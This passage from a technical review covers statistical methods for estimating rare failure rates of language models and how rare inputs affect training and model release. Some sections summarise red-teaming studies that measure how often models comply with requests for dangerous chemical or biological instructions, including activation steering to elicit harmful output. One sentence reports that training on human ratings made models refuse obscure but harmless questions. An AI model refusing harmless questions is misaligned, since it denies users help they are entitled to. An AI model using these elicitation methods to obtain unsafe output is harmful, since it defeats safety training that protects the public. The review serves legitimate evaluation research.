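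The cleaning method misses a faulty question if every model gives the answer in the key. The cleaned sets are also small, so a perfect score on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.1%.

Open-ended answers have no simple answer key, so researchers often use another model to judge them. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared an automated judge with a person on 200 responses and found that they agreed on 80%. Even a much better judge can raise more false alarms than there are real failures. Suppose it catches every real failure but also flags one good answer in 1,000. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the measured rate will be about 11 in 10,000, and ten of every eleven flagged answers will be fine. A person can recheck the flagged answers with little effort, but finding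 failures that the judge missed would mean reading the answers it passed.

### Testing failure-prone inputs more often

Testers can reduce the number of runs by importance sampling. They test failure-prone inputs more often than those inputs naturally occur, then give each resulting failure less weight. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the tested inputs. The term f(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it does not, p(x) is how often x occurs in the traffic of interest, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test. If an input is 50 times as common in the test as in traffic, each failure on it counts for one fiftieth. The estimate is correct on average as long as the test gives some chance to every input on which the model can fail.

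Suppose that 1% of inputs are failure-prone, and that the model fails on 0.9% of these and about 1 in 99,000 of the rest. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, and the failure-prone inputs account for 90% of all failures. The table shows how many queries a tester needs to estimate the overall rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate.

| Share of the test drawn from failure-prone inputs | Queries needed | Reduction |
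|---|---|---|
| 1% (as in traffic) | 1,000,000 | None |
| 23% | 167,000 | 6.0-fold |
| 50% | 216,000 | 4.6-fold |
| 90% | 1,000,000 | None |

The other inputs limit the gain. When half the test comes from the failure-prone group, each failure there has a weight of 0.02, while each failure elsewhere has a weight of 1.98. The other inputs account for only 10% of failures but 92% of the remaining uncertainty. Even a tester who knew the failure-prone group's failure rate exactly could reduce the number of queries only about tenfold. Drawing too much of the test from that group removes the benefit altogether, as the last row shows.

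The result can also look more precise than it is. With 216,000 queries split evenly, the tester expects about 970 failures from the failure-prone group but only one from the others. About a third of the time, the others produce none, and the estimate is then about 10% too low even though its apparent standard error is only about 3%.

### Learning which inputs cause failures

Testers seldom know in advance which inputs are likely to cause failures. Kim and colleagues developed a way to learn this from the failures. They turned GSM8K problems into nine templates with about 100,000 versions each. In one template, the task is to calculate the combined length of the remoras attached to a fish as a percentage of the fish's length. The versions differ in a person's name, the kind of fish and three numbers.

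The researchers tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each problem several times, and its most common answer counted as its response. This vote removes most random errors and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong.

These failures were concentrated on particular values. On a template about making coffee, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the recipe's ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. The model then needlessly converted one cup of water into 16 teaspoons. On a template about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss's failures occurred when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. Gemini repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43, and the value 35 accounted for 81% of its failures on one template.

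To find such values without testing every version, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events. It works as follows:

1. Start by making every value of each parameter equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems and record which ones the model fails.
3. For each value, calculate its share of the failures, using the weights p(x)/q(x) to correct for uneven sampling.
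4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. Return to step 2, for ten rounds in total.
6. Mix the final distribution with some uniform sampling (10% to 50%), so that every problem keeps a reasonable chance of selection.

The researchers then applied the importance-sampling formula, which needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. This largest reduction was for Gemini on one template with 16 answers per vote. With four answers per vote, the reduction on the same template was at most 1.3-fold, and no other combination of model and template exceeded about 17-fold. Where Gemini failed on 2.6% of the versions of a template, the failures were more spread out and the method saved almost no runs.

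These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kim and colleagues tried many sample sizes and reported the best trade-offs. A tester choosing a sample size in advance would not know which would work best. The method also adjusts each parameter separately, so it may be less efficient when a failure depends on a combination of values.

The estimates revealed differences that an ordinary test would miss. On the fish template, with 16 answers per vote, gpt-oss failed on 0.025% of problems, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%. All three were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. In 1,000 ordinary trials, each model would fail less than once on average.

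The failure rates apply to majority votes, so a user who receives a single answer may see more errors. They also assume that every version of a problem is equally likely. If users sent versions of the juggling problem containing the fraction two sevenths half as often as the test did, gpt-oss's overall failure rate on that problem would fall by about 40%.

### Forecasting failures before they occur

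The cross-entropy method can't learn until the model has failed at least once. Jones, Tong and colleagues instead measure how close a model comes to failing (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). Their method starts with a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a single response to it shows an unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a safe answer in testing may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. When the behaviour is a specific sentence, testers can calculate this probability from those the model assigns to the sentence's tokens, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

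The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as the number of queries grows, since a larger set is more likely to include an unusually risky one. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Extending the line to the point where the share is 1/n gives a forecast of the highest score among n queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

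Suppose, for example, that the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. If the trend follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent. The forecast is therefore 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably show no failures, but in a deployment of 100,000 queries, the model would fail about one time in ten on the riskiest query.

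A service can also fail when no single query is high-risk. The probability of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues mainly tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries, although they created the largest sets by reusing queries from a pool of 100,000.

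The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). If that average covers the same forecasts as the earlier 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the true probabilities were extremely small, however, so an error of this size might make little practical difference. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

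Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can give harmful instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

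*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies three sources of error in these forecasts. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true relationship curves, extending a straight line can make the forecast too high or too low. And if the test lacks a rare kind of input on which the model is especially likely to fail, the forecast will be too low. For example, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing a given kind of query that makes up 1 in 10,000, while a deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about ten.

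The error from missing inputs may be serious on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one test with Qwen3-0.6B, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues tested on queries that a model generated from a fixed set of instructions, and those queries were probably more uniform than what real users type.

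### Failure rates for a single query

Several papers from 2026 use related statistics to measure how often a model fails on one fixed query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests when giving their most likely response. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama had complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%.

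Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more likely, sampled from the result, and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge.

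The failure rate for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to the rate for another. For one request to Qwen, the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from 0.0002 to 0.45. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst result on unseen queries, and the predictions were good. But they split the reworded queries at random, so almost every "unseen" query had other versions of itself in the test set. Predicting the worst result for entirely new requests would be harder.

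Two further methods reduce the work in different ways. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. As the model writes, the method shifts effort towards partial responses whose internal representations suggest that a failure is more likely. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies safety-trained models. It uses the changes that safety training made to token probabilities to find a way of making failures more common, measures the higher rate, and extrapolates back to the original model. With about 1,000 labelled runs and an unlabelled scan that took little compute, it estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

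### Very long answers and artificial prompts

Testers can also estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* did this for excessively long responses, which waste computing time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, it started with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of responses had at least 878 tokens. It then varied the prompts behind those responses, kept only variants whose responses also reached 878 tokens, and found the longest tenth again. After three such steps, about a third of the remaining responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs. The same number of ordinary samples would have produced about one such response.

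The corresponding estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 1 in 76. The prompts were artificial, so neither figure describes ordinary use. Each prompt contained 40 tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary of a small model, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Using a different model to construct the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. The paper presents its probabilities only as a way to compare models on the same prompts.

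### Comparing estimates and choosing prompts to repeat

When several methods give different estimates, developers need a way to score them. Common measures of error become infinite if a method estimates a probability of exactly zero, which often happens with rare failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that remains finite. For a true probability r and an estimate e, it is

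∫ (t − r)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from r to e.

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when e is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the score penalises underestimates. When α is about 1.5, the score penalises an estimate ten times too low roughly as much as one ten times too high, and a higher α penalises the underestimate more. The score is "proper", meaning that a tester gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate.

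The choice of α changed which method did best. With roughly equal penalties, Parulekar and Liu's method beat its strongest rival on two of three models and tied on the other. With a higher penalty for underestimates, the rival did better because its estimates tended to be too high. A developer deciding whether a dangerous failure is rare enough might reasonably prefer that bias. The models had only one, two or four layers, which made it practical to estimate the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Even with that many inputs, an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times, so the true probabilities of the rarest events remained uncertain.

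Knowing which prompts cause failures is sometimes more important to a tester than knowing how often failures occur. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts five times each on Qwen 2.5 7B, then 150 times each. The overall rate of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five runs and a 22% chance of passing all 150.

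A classifier trained on the five-run results ranked the apparently safe prompts by how likely they were to fail later. The top-ranked tenth contained 25.4% of the failing prompts for Qwen and 18.7% for a second model, Gemma 3n, compared with the 10% expected by chance. For Qwen, simply choosing prompts that resembled earlier failures worked almost as well. The ranking helps a developer decide which prompts to run more times, but checking only the top tenth would miss most of the hidden failures.

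### What each method assumes about the inputs

A failure rate depends on which inputs the model receives, so the 3/n rule bounds the failure rate in deployment only if the test queries are a random sample of what users will send. The assumptions behind the other methods are shown below.

| Source | Inputs to which the results apply |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Versions of a maths template, all equally likely |
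| Jones and colleagues | New queries from the same source as the test queries |
| Angell and colleagues | The exact wording of each tested query |
| *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* | Artificial prompts from a specified random process |
| Parulekar and Liu | Random text from eight specified distributions |
| Broadwater and Broadwater | The prompts in a fixed benchmark |

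More runs can't correct a wrong assumption about the inputs. In the worked example, if failure-prone inputs made up 2% of traffic instead of 1%, the true failure rate would be 1.9 in 10,000, nearly double the estimate. A tester who had recorded each group's failure rate could correct the estimate without running the model again, by multiplying each rate by the group's new share of traffic and adding the results. This would work only if the mix of inputs within each group stayed the same, which depends on how the tester chose the groups. Replaying real conversations before release gives a more realistic mix of inputs, but bounding a failure rate at 1 in 100,000 would still take hundreds of thousands of conversations.

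## Using rare-input tests in training

A developer who finds a slice with a high failure rate looks for the cause, changes the training data or the objective (the quantity that training tries to minimise), and measures the slice again with fresh questions. The developer repeats these steps as needed.

Suppose a model gets 40% of a set of Amharic questions right. If it answers the same questions correctly in English, it has encoded the facts, and more Amharic text may help. If it fails in both languages but succeeds when it generates reasoning before answering, the problem is recall. If it fails in every condition, it may never have encoded the facts, and needs training documents that contain them.

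If a developer misdiagnoses why a model fails on rare inputs, the effort spent fixing it is wasted. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes small models that memorised single facts perfectly but failed on questions that combine two of them. Nine ways of augmenting the training data left accuracy at chance for entities that had never appeared in combined facts during pre-training. A developer who assumed the models lacked the facts and added more text about each one would probably have seen no improvement.

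For the final measurement, a developer also needs about 1,560 fresh questions for the old model and another 1,560 for the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces that number and prevents the developer from mistaking an easier set for progress.

### How frequency affects learning

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text. If group g makes up a share p_g of the examples and has average loss L_g, the overall average is Σ p_g L_g. Training reduces this average by adjusting the parameters according to its gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter. The gradient is Σ p_g ∇L_g, so a group that makes up one example in 10,000 has a weight of one ten-thousandth in it.

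*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect with a simple calculation. Suppose each kind of example k has frequency π_k and its own parameter, whose ideal value is zero. Plain gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple α of the gradient at each step. After t steps, the remaining error is (1 − απ_k)ᵗ times the original. If α is just large enough to correct the most common kind in one step, a kind that is a thousand times rarer still has 37% of its error after 1,000 steps. Raising α much further would make training on the common kind unstable.

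When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model this way, it made little or no progress on rare words. Adam, a widely used training method, made progress on words of every frequency. It divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient, which largely cancels the effect of frequency in the simple calculation. So a rare fact can make up a small share of the gradient without making up an equally small share of the learning.

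Adam adjusts each parameter separately, so it helps less when common and rare facts share parameters. A newer method, Muon, rescales the update to a whole matrix of parameters so that it is equally strong in every independent direction. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on biographies of more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Both methods reached near-perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often, but Muon did substantially better on those who appeared rarely. Muon also lowered the loss on ordinary web text, so the improvement on rare facts did not seem to make the model worse on common material.

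Other changes to training can make a model less reliable on rare queries while barely changing its average loss. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models with 16-bit arithmetic and with a simulated 4-bit format that could make training cheaper. On invented biographies, the 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many exposures to a fact as the 16-bit models to recall it equally well, although their loss was only about 0.5% higher. When the biographies were a small part of a body of web text, the 4-bit models needed 1.52 times as many exposures, and their loss was 2% higher.

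Each biography appeared between 1 and 256 times, and those that appeared 256 times made up half of all the text about facts. The loss therefore mostly reflected facts that both kinds of model had already learned. The main comparison used models with about 40 million parameters, so the effect on a large commercial model could be quite different.

### Giving rare groups more weight

A developer can also change the objective. Replacing the shares p_g with chosen weights w_g gives the weighted loss Σ w_g L_g, which might count every group equally. A more extreme choice is to minimise the loss of whichever group is worst:

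minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Suppose a group with 99% of the examples has a loss of 1 and a group with 1% has a loss of 3. Halving the rare group's loss lowers the average only from 1.02 to about 1.01, but it lowers the worst-group loss from 3 to 1.5.

This worst-group objective is called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it on several classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. One was trained on CelebA photographs to identify hair colour. Its smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Another was trained on MultiNLI sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table compares accuracy on new examples under ordinary training and under group DRO.

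| Data and length of training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, until the model fits all the data | 94.8% → 94.7% | 41.1% → 41.1% |
| Photographs, stopped early | 94.6% → 91.8% | 25.0% → 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs, until the model fits all the data | 82.5% → 82.0% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Sentence pairs, stopped early | 82.8% → 81.4% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

Group DRO made almost no difference to models that had learned to classify nearly every training example correctly. Their training loss was close to zero for every group, which left nothing for the worst-group objective to reduce, even though the models still did badly on new examples from the rare group. Stopping training early kept the models from fitting every example, so the objective determined which groups they fitted best. This lowered average accuracy by one to three points. A third dataset, of birds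 on mismatched backgrounds, was a partial exception: group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even without early stopping.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that the problem affects a broad class of weighting methods. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples, each update moves the parameters by some combination of the training inputs. The weights change the combination, but only one reachable set of parameters fits all the training data exactly, so every weighting ends at the same model. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks and show that light regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) does not change it.

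The proof is most relevant to fine-tuning that repeats a small dataset until the model fits it. According to Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, much post-training uses most examples only once, so weighting may work better there. Their method estimates the current loss on each source of data, adds a bonus for sources it has not sampled recently, and takes the next batch from the source with the highest total.

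In six comparisons on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, this method raised accuracy on the worst source by 1.4 to 7.0 points compared with sampling all sources equally. Average accuracy rose in three comparisons and fell in the other three. The clearest losses in average accuracy came from fine-tuning on maths and instruction-following examples, with one test for each skill. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 28.5% on the weaker test but fell from 51.6% to 47.3% on the stronger one (inferred from the averages), which is a poor trade unless the weaker skill matters much more.

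The sources in that study were kinds of task, such as coding, and none was especially rare. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped maths problems by how often the model currently solved them. Giving more weight to the harder groups raised pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, by about 10% relative to ordinary training. A user who asks only once may benefit less, because pass@8 requires just one of the eight attempts to succeed.

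Weighting by loss can also direct training towards mistakes in the data. A group full of wrong labels keeps a high loss however long training lasts, so the method keeps giving it a high weight. A developer therefore needs to check the labels in a group before increasing its weight.

### How much rare material to include

Adding a little text about a rare subject may teach a model nothing about it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with web text and trained a 70-million-parameter model on the mixture. When biographies made up 25% of the text or less, the model learned almost none of them. At 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to improve steadily only when the share exceeded 30%.

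Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. To reduce its total loss, the model should use each unit of capacity where it lowers the loss most. A fact that appears too rarely is worth less than a further improvement on web text, so the model does not learn it. If the loss on web text falls with model size M in proportion to M⁻ᵃ, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning is proportional to

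1/M^(a+1).

Experiments with biographies of varying frequency gave an exponent of 1.15, reasonably close to the predicted 1.28. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts 14 times rarer.

Lu and Zhang's models learned many facts from fewer than 100 exposures, which seems to contradict the failure after 3,000. The difference may lie in each person's share of the training text. Text about someone who appeared 64 times made up about four millionths of Lu and Zhang's billion tokens. In Gu and colleagues' failed run, each person's share was only about 0.6 millionths, because that run was much longer. The models and the number of people also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

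Tests on small models can mislead developers choosing a data mixture, because a small model may learn nothing from a dataset that would help a large one. The threshold is probably less sudden in real datasets than in the invented biographies, since the facts in real datasets vary in frequency and difficulty.

Gu and colleagues tried two ways of getting facts above the threshold. One was to discard some of the biographies and repeat the rest more often. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up an acceptable share of the training data. After the researchers randomly discarded half of them, accuracy across the full set rose to 37.5%, with no more than a 2% loss on general tasks. The model could not learn the discarded half, so this method suits a developer who knows which facts matter.

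The other method was to add short versions of the facts in real Wikipedia biographies, giving each person's name, birth date and occupation in a compact format. Adding short versions equal to 10% of the biographies' length quadrupled the number of facts learned, and adding 30% raised it twentyfold. The researchers stopped training if the loss on general text rose by 0.05, which corresponded to a drop of about 2% on other tasks. These are large gains for little extra text, but they started from a low base and concerned only a few simple facts about each person.

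### Filtered and synthetic text

Quality filters, which score each document and discard those with low scores, also change the mixture, sometimes by accident. A filter trained to give high scores to edited prose, such as encyclopaedia articles, may discard a larger share of writing in dialects. Suppose a dialect makes up 0.3% of the collected text, and the filter keeps 20% of it but 60% of everything else. The dialect's share then falls to 0.1%. If the threshold results apply, facts that appear only in that dialect could become unlearnable. A developer can check for this by comparing each language variety's share before and after filtering, then testing models trained on the filtered and unfiltered text.

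Text written by a model can lose rare facts even if the model is excellent. If a model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in a million training documents and writes a million new ones, a fact that appeared in one original document has a 37% chance of being absent from the new set. If each new model trains only on the previous model's output, about 84% of such facts will have vanished after ten rounds, while a fact that began in 100 documents will almost certainly survive. Keeping the original documents in the training mixture prevents this loss.

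Real models are likely to do worse than this, because common ways of generating text exclude the least probable tokens. Badhe and colleagues point out that these often include the correct token for a rare fact. Asking a model for unusual content may not help much, as the LINK experiments showed.

Synthetic text can nevertheless improve recall of rare facts if it is based on documents that contain them. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of synthetic text based on Wikipedia, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pre-training text. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, was 23.5%, compared with 7.3% for the original model. Accuracy on more common questions also rose, from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA. The model went through the mixture four times, for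 a total of eight trillion tokens, and this comparison does not separate the effect of the synthetic text from that of the extra training.

### Rewards for factual answers

In post-training, developers can reward a model for accurate statements, but checking every sentence takes a lot of resources. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) propose CorVer, a signal that requires fewer resources. A small model extracts the subject and object of each sentence, and a search index counts how often the two appear near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence's reward is −0.2 for no co-occurrences, −0.1 for one to four, 0 for five to nineteen, and +0.1 for twenty or more. A separate reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.

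This signal is biased against true statements that are rare. In a manual check of 700 sentences, 81% of those with a count of at least twenty were correct, but 24% of those with a count of zero were also correct. The training would penalise these correct zero-count sentences as heavily as the false ones.

Across six models, accuracy on rare facts still rose by an average of 8.1 points on PopQA and 2.3 on SimpleQA, compared with 9.4 on Natural Questions, which is more similar to the training questions. The models had no access to Wikipedia when they answered, and the training questions came from other datasets, so much of the improvement probably reflects better recall of facts the models had already encoded. But the correctness reward penalises "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, so a model trained this way may give more confident wrong answers about obscure subjects as well as more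 right ones.

In preference optimisation, developers train a model to favour the better answer in each pair, which can narrow the range of answers it produces. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) paired correct facts with the model's own most likely wrong answers. They then generated several answers to each PopQA question and checked whether any was correct.

| Model | Original | Preference training alone | Combined with ordinary training on the facts |
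|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6% | 18.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.1% | 22.2% | 74.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 48.7% | 26.0% | 51.4% |

After preference training alone, the correct answer appeared much less often among the models' candidate answers. The same happened on a second set of facts, even though the models' top answers on that set became more accurate. Adding ordinary next-token training on the correct facts prevented this drop.

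These pairs compared true and false answers, so the results may not apply to human ratings of helpfulness or style. Badhe and colleagues cite work in which training on human ratings made models give more generic answers and refuse obscure but harmless questions. This effect may also appear in Liu and colleagues' results, where the standard post-trained version of Qwen3-4B had a correct candidate for 24.1% of PopQA questions, compared with 31.6% for the pre-trained version. That gap could come from any part of post-training, or from a question format that suited the pre-trained version better.

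### Experiments that complete the loop

Few experiments measure a gap on rare inputs, try to repair it and then measure both rare and common inputs again. Lu and Zhang come close. After finding that 4-bit training slowed the learning of rare facts, they tried an adapted version of a published training recipe. On the invented biographies, the recipe removed 60% of the difference in average loss but only 42% of the extra exposures needed. When the biographies were mixed with web text, it removed only about an eighth of the extra exposures, though that estimate is very uncertain. A developer who looked only at the loss would have overestimated the repair.

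Gu and colleagues also checked general ability. But both studies used small models, and most of the people in their data were fictional. None of the experiments in this section starts with a group of real user queries that a released model got wrong, then tests the repaired model on new queries from the same group. The case for using tail evaluation in training therefore depends largely on evidence about each step separately.

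### Training on the test

One objection is that a slice stops being a fair test once developers use it to guide training. Suppose a model can answer 30% of a certain kind of question, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test questions because they leaked into its training data. It will score 44%. Such leaks can be accidental, since public test questions can end up in text collected from the web.

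When a rule determines the answer, the solution is to write new questions. Templates like those in the work on rare maths failures can produce thousands. Arbitrary facts are harder to test, because a fair test of recall has to use facts that the training text contains. The developer can draw two random samples of rare facts, study the errors on one, and leave the other untouched until the end. Any change to the training data should then apply to the whole pool that both samples came from. If accuracy rises only on the sample that the developer studied, the change has not improved recall across the rest of the tail.

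In the PretrainRL experiments, continued training alone, without preference pairs, raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA from 13.1% to 30.0%, and the full method raised it to 37.7%. Such a large gain from plain training suggests that the training text covered many of the tested facts. If so, the results show that the method teaches chosen facts well, but they provide little evidence about rare facts outside the training set.

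### Privacy and general capability

Training a model to remember rare material can also expose private information. Li and colleagues describe attacks that infer whether a particular record was in the training data or reconstruct parts of it. A compact biography format that helps a model remember the birth dates of public figures would work equally well for private individuals.

Privacy-preserving training reduces this risk but makes models less accurate on atypical examples, and Li and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy can harm minority groups. Removing personal records before training is more selective. A developer can then teach a model about rare diseases or small languages without teaching it about individual patients, though names and other identifying details are hard to remove completely.

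Another objection is that developers would do better to improve models in general. The threshold results give this some support because larger models can learn rarer facts without anyone having to choose which ones. CorVer's average gain across five tests also rose from 4.6 points for Qwen3-4B to 11.3 for Qwen3-14B, but the smaller Llama model gained more than the larger one.

Targeted changes can take much less compute, however. Gu and colleagues estimate that adding 10% of compact text roughly doubled how often each fact appeared. Given the exponent they measured, that should help the chosen facts about as much as making the model 1.8 times larger. The larger model would also improve on facts that nobody had thought to include, so the better choice depends on how well the developer knows what users need. Even a developer who relies entirely on general improvements has a reason to test rare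 facts during training, because a compute-saving method such as 4-bit arithmetic can slow the learning of those facts while barely changing the average loss.

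## Using rare-input tests to choose and release a model

A developer usually finishes training with several candidate models and has to choose one to release. Consider an invented service whose traffic is 86% common queries and 14% rare ones. Model A errs on 1% of the common queries and 25% of the rare ones, while model B errs on 2% and 20%. A has the lower overall error rate, 4.4% against 4.5%, but B is the better choice if an error on a rare query does three times as much harm as one on a common query. If an error on a common query does one unit of harm, 100 queries result in 11.4 units with A and 10.1 with B.

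The choice is sensitive to both assumptions. B becomes the better choice once a rare error is weighted about 1.23 times as heavily as a common one. If all errors are weighted equally, B is still the better choice when rare queries make up more than a sixth of traffic.

Testing common and rare queries separately also makes the two models easier to tell apart. The developer would need about 260,000 queries per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in overall error, because A's advantage on common queries nearly cancels B's on rare ones. Detecting the two differences separately would take about 2,300 common queries and 1,100 rare ones per model.

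### Models with equal scores

Ordinary tests may leave a developer with many candidate models that look equally good. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models with similar scores on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. These models may behave differently on inputs that are rare in the held-out data. A developer who looks only at held-out scores therefore chooses among them arbitrarily, and the released model's behaviour can depend on the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

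To test this, D'Amour and colleagues changed only such arbitrary details in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. The models had similar held-out scores but differed on stress tests, which included comparisons across slices. This variation matters because a developer can select a better model only if the candidates differ. When the training data are misleading, all the candidates may share a fault. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, and retraining it with a new seed would probably not have helped.

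There is some evidence of underspecification in language models, mostly from small ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their random seed, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. By the end of training, the models' predictions were largely similar for common tokens, but they differed more for rare tokens than they had before training began.

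That comparison makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because untrained models agree only by giving every token about the same probability. Larger models also converged faster, so the disagreement may be smaller in commercial models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) found highly consistent training across seeds in the same family of models, apart from a few outlier runs. The two findings are compatible if the differences lie mostly in rare material, but neither study shows that one seed produces better answers to rare questions than another.

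Models with similar accuracy can also give different answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned an older model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy averaged 85% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but any two of the models disagreed on about 5% of the questions. If those disagreements fell mostly in one slice, the choice of seed would matter to users who send such questions, but the experiment did not examine slices.

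### When accuracy rises together

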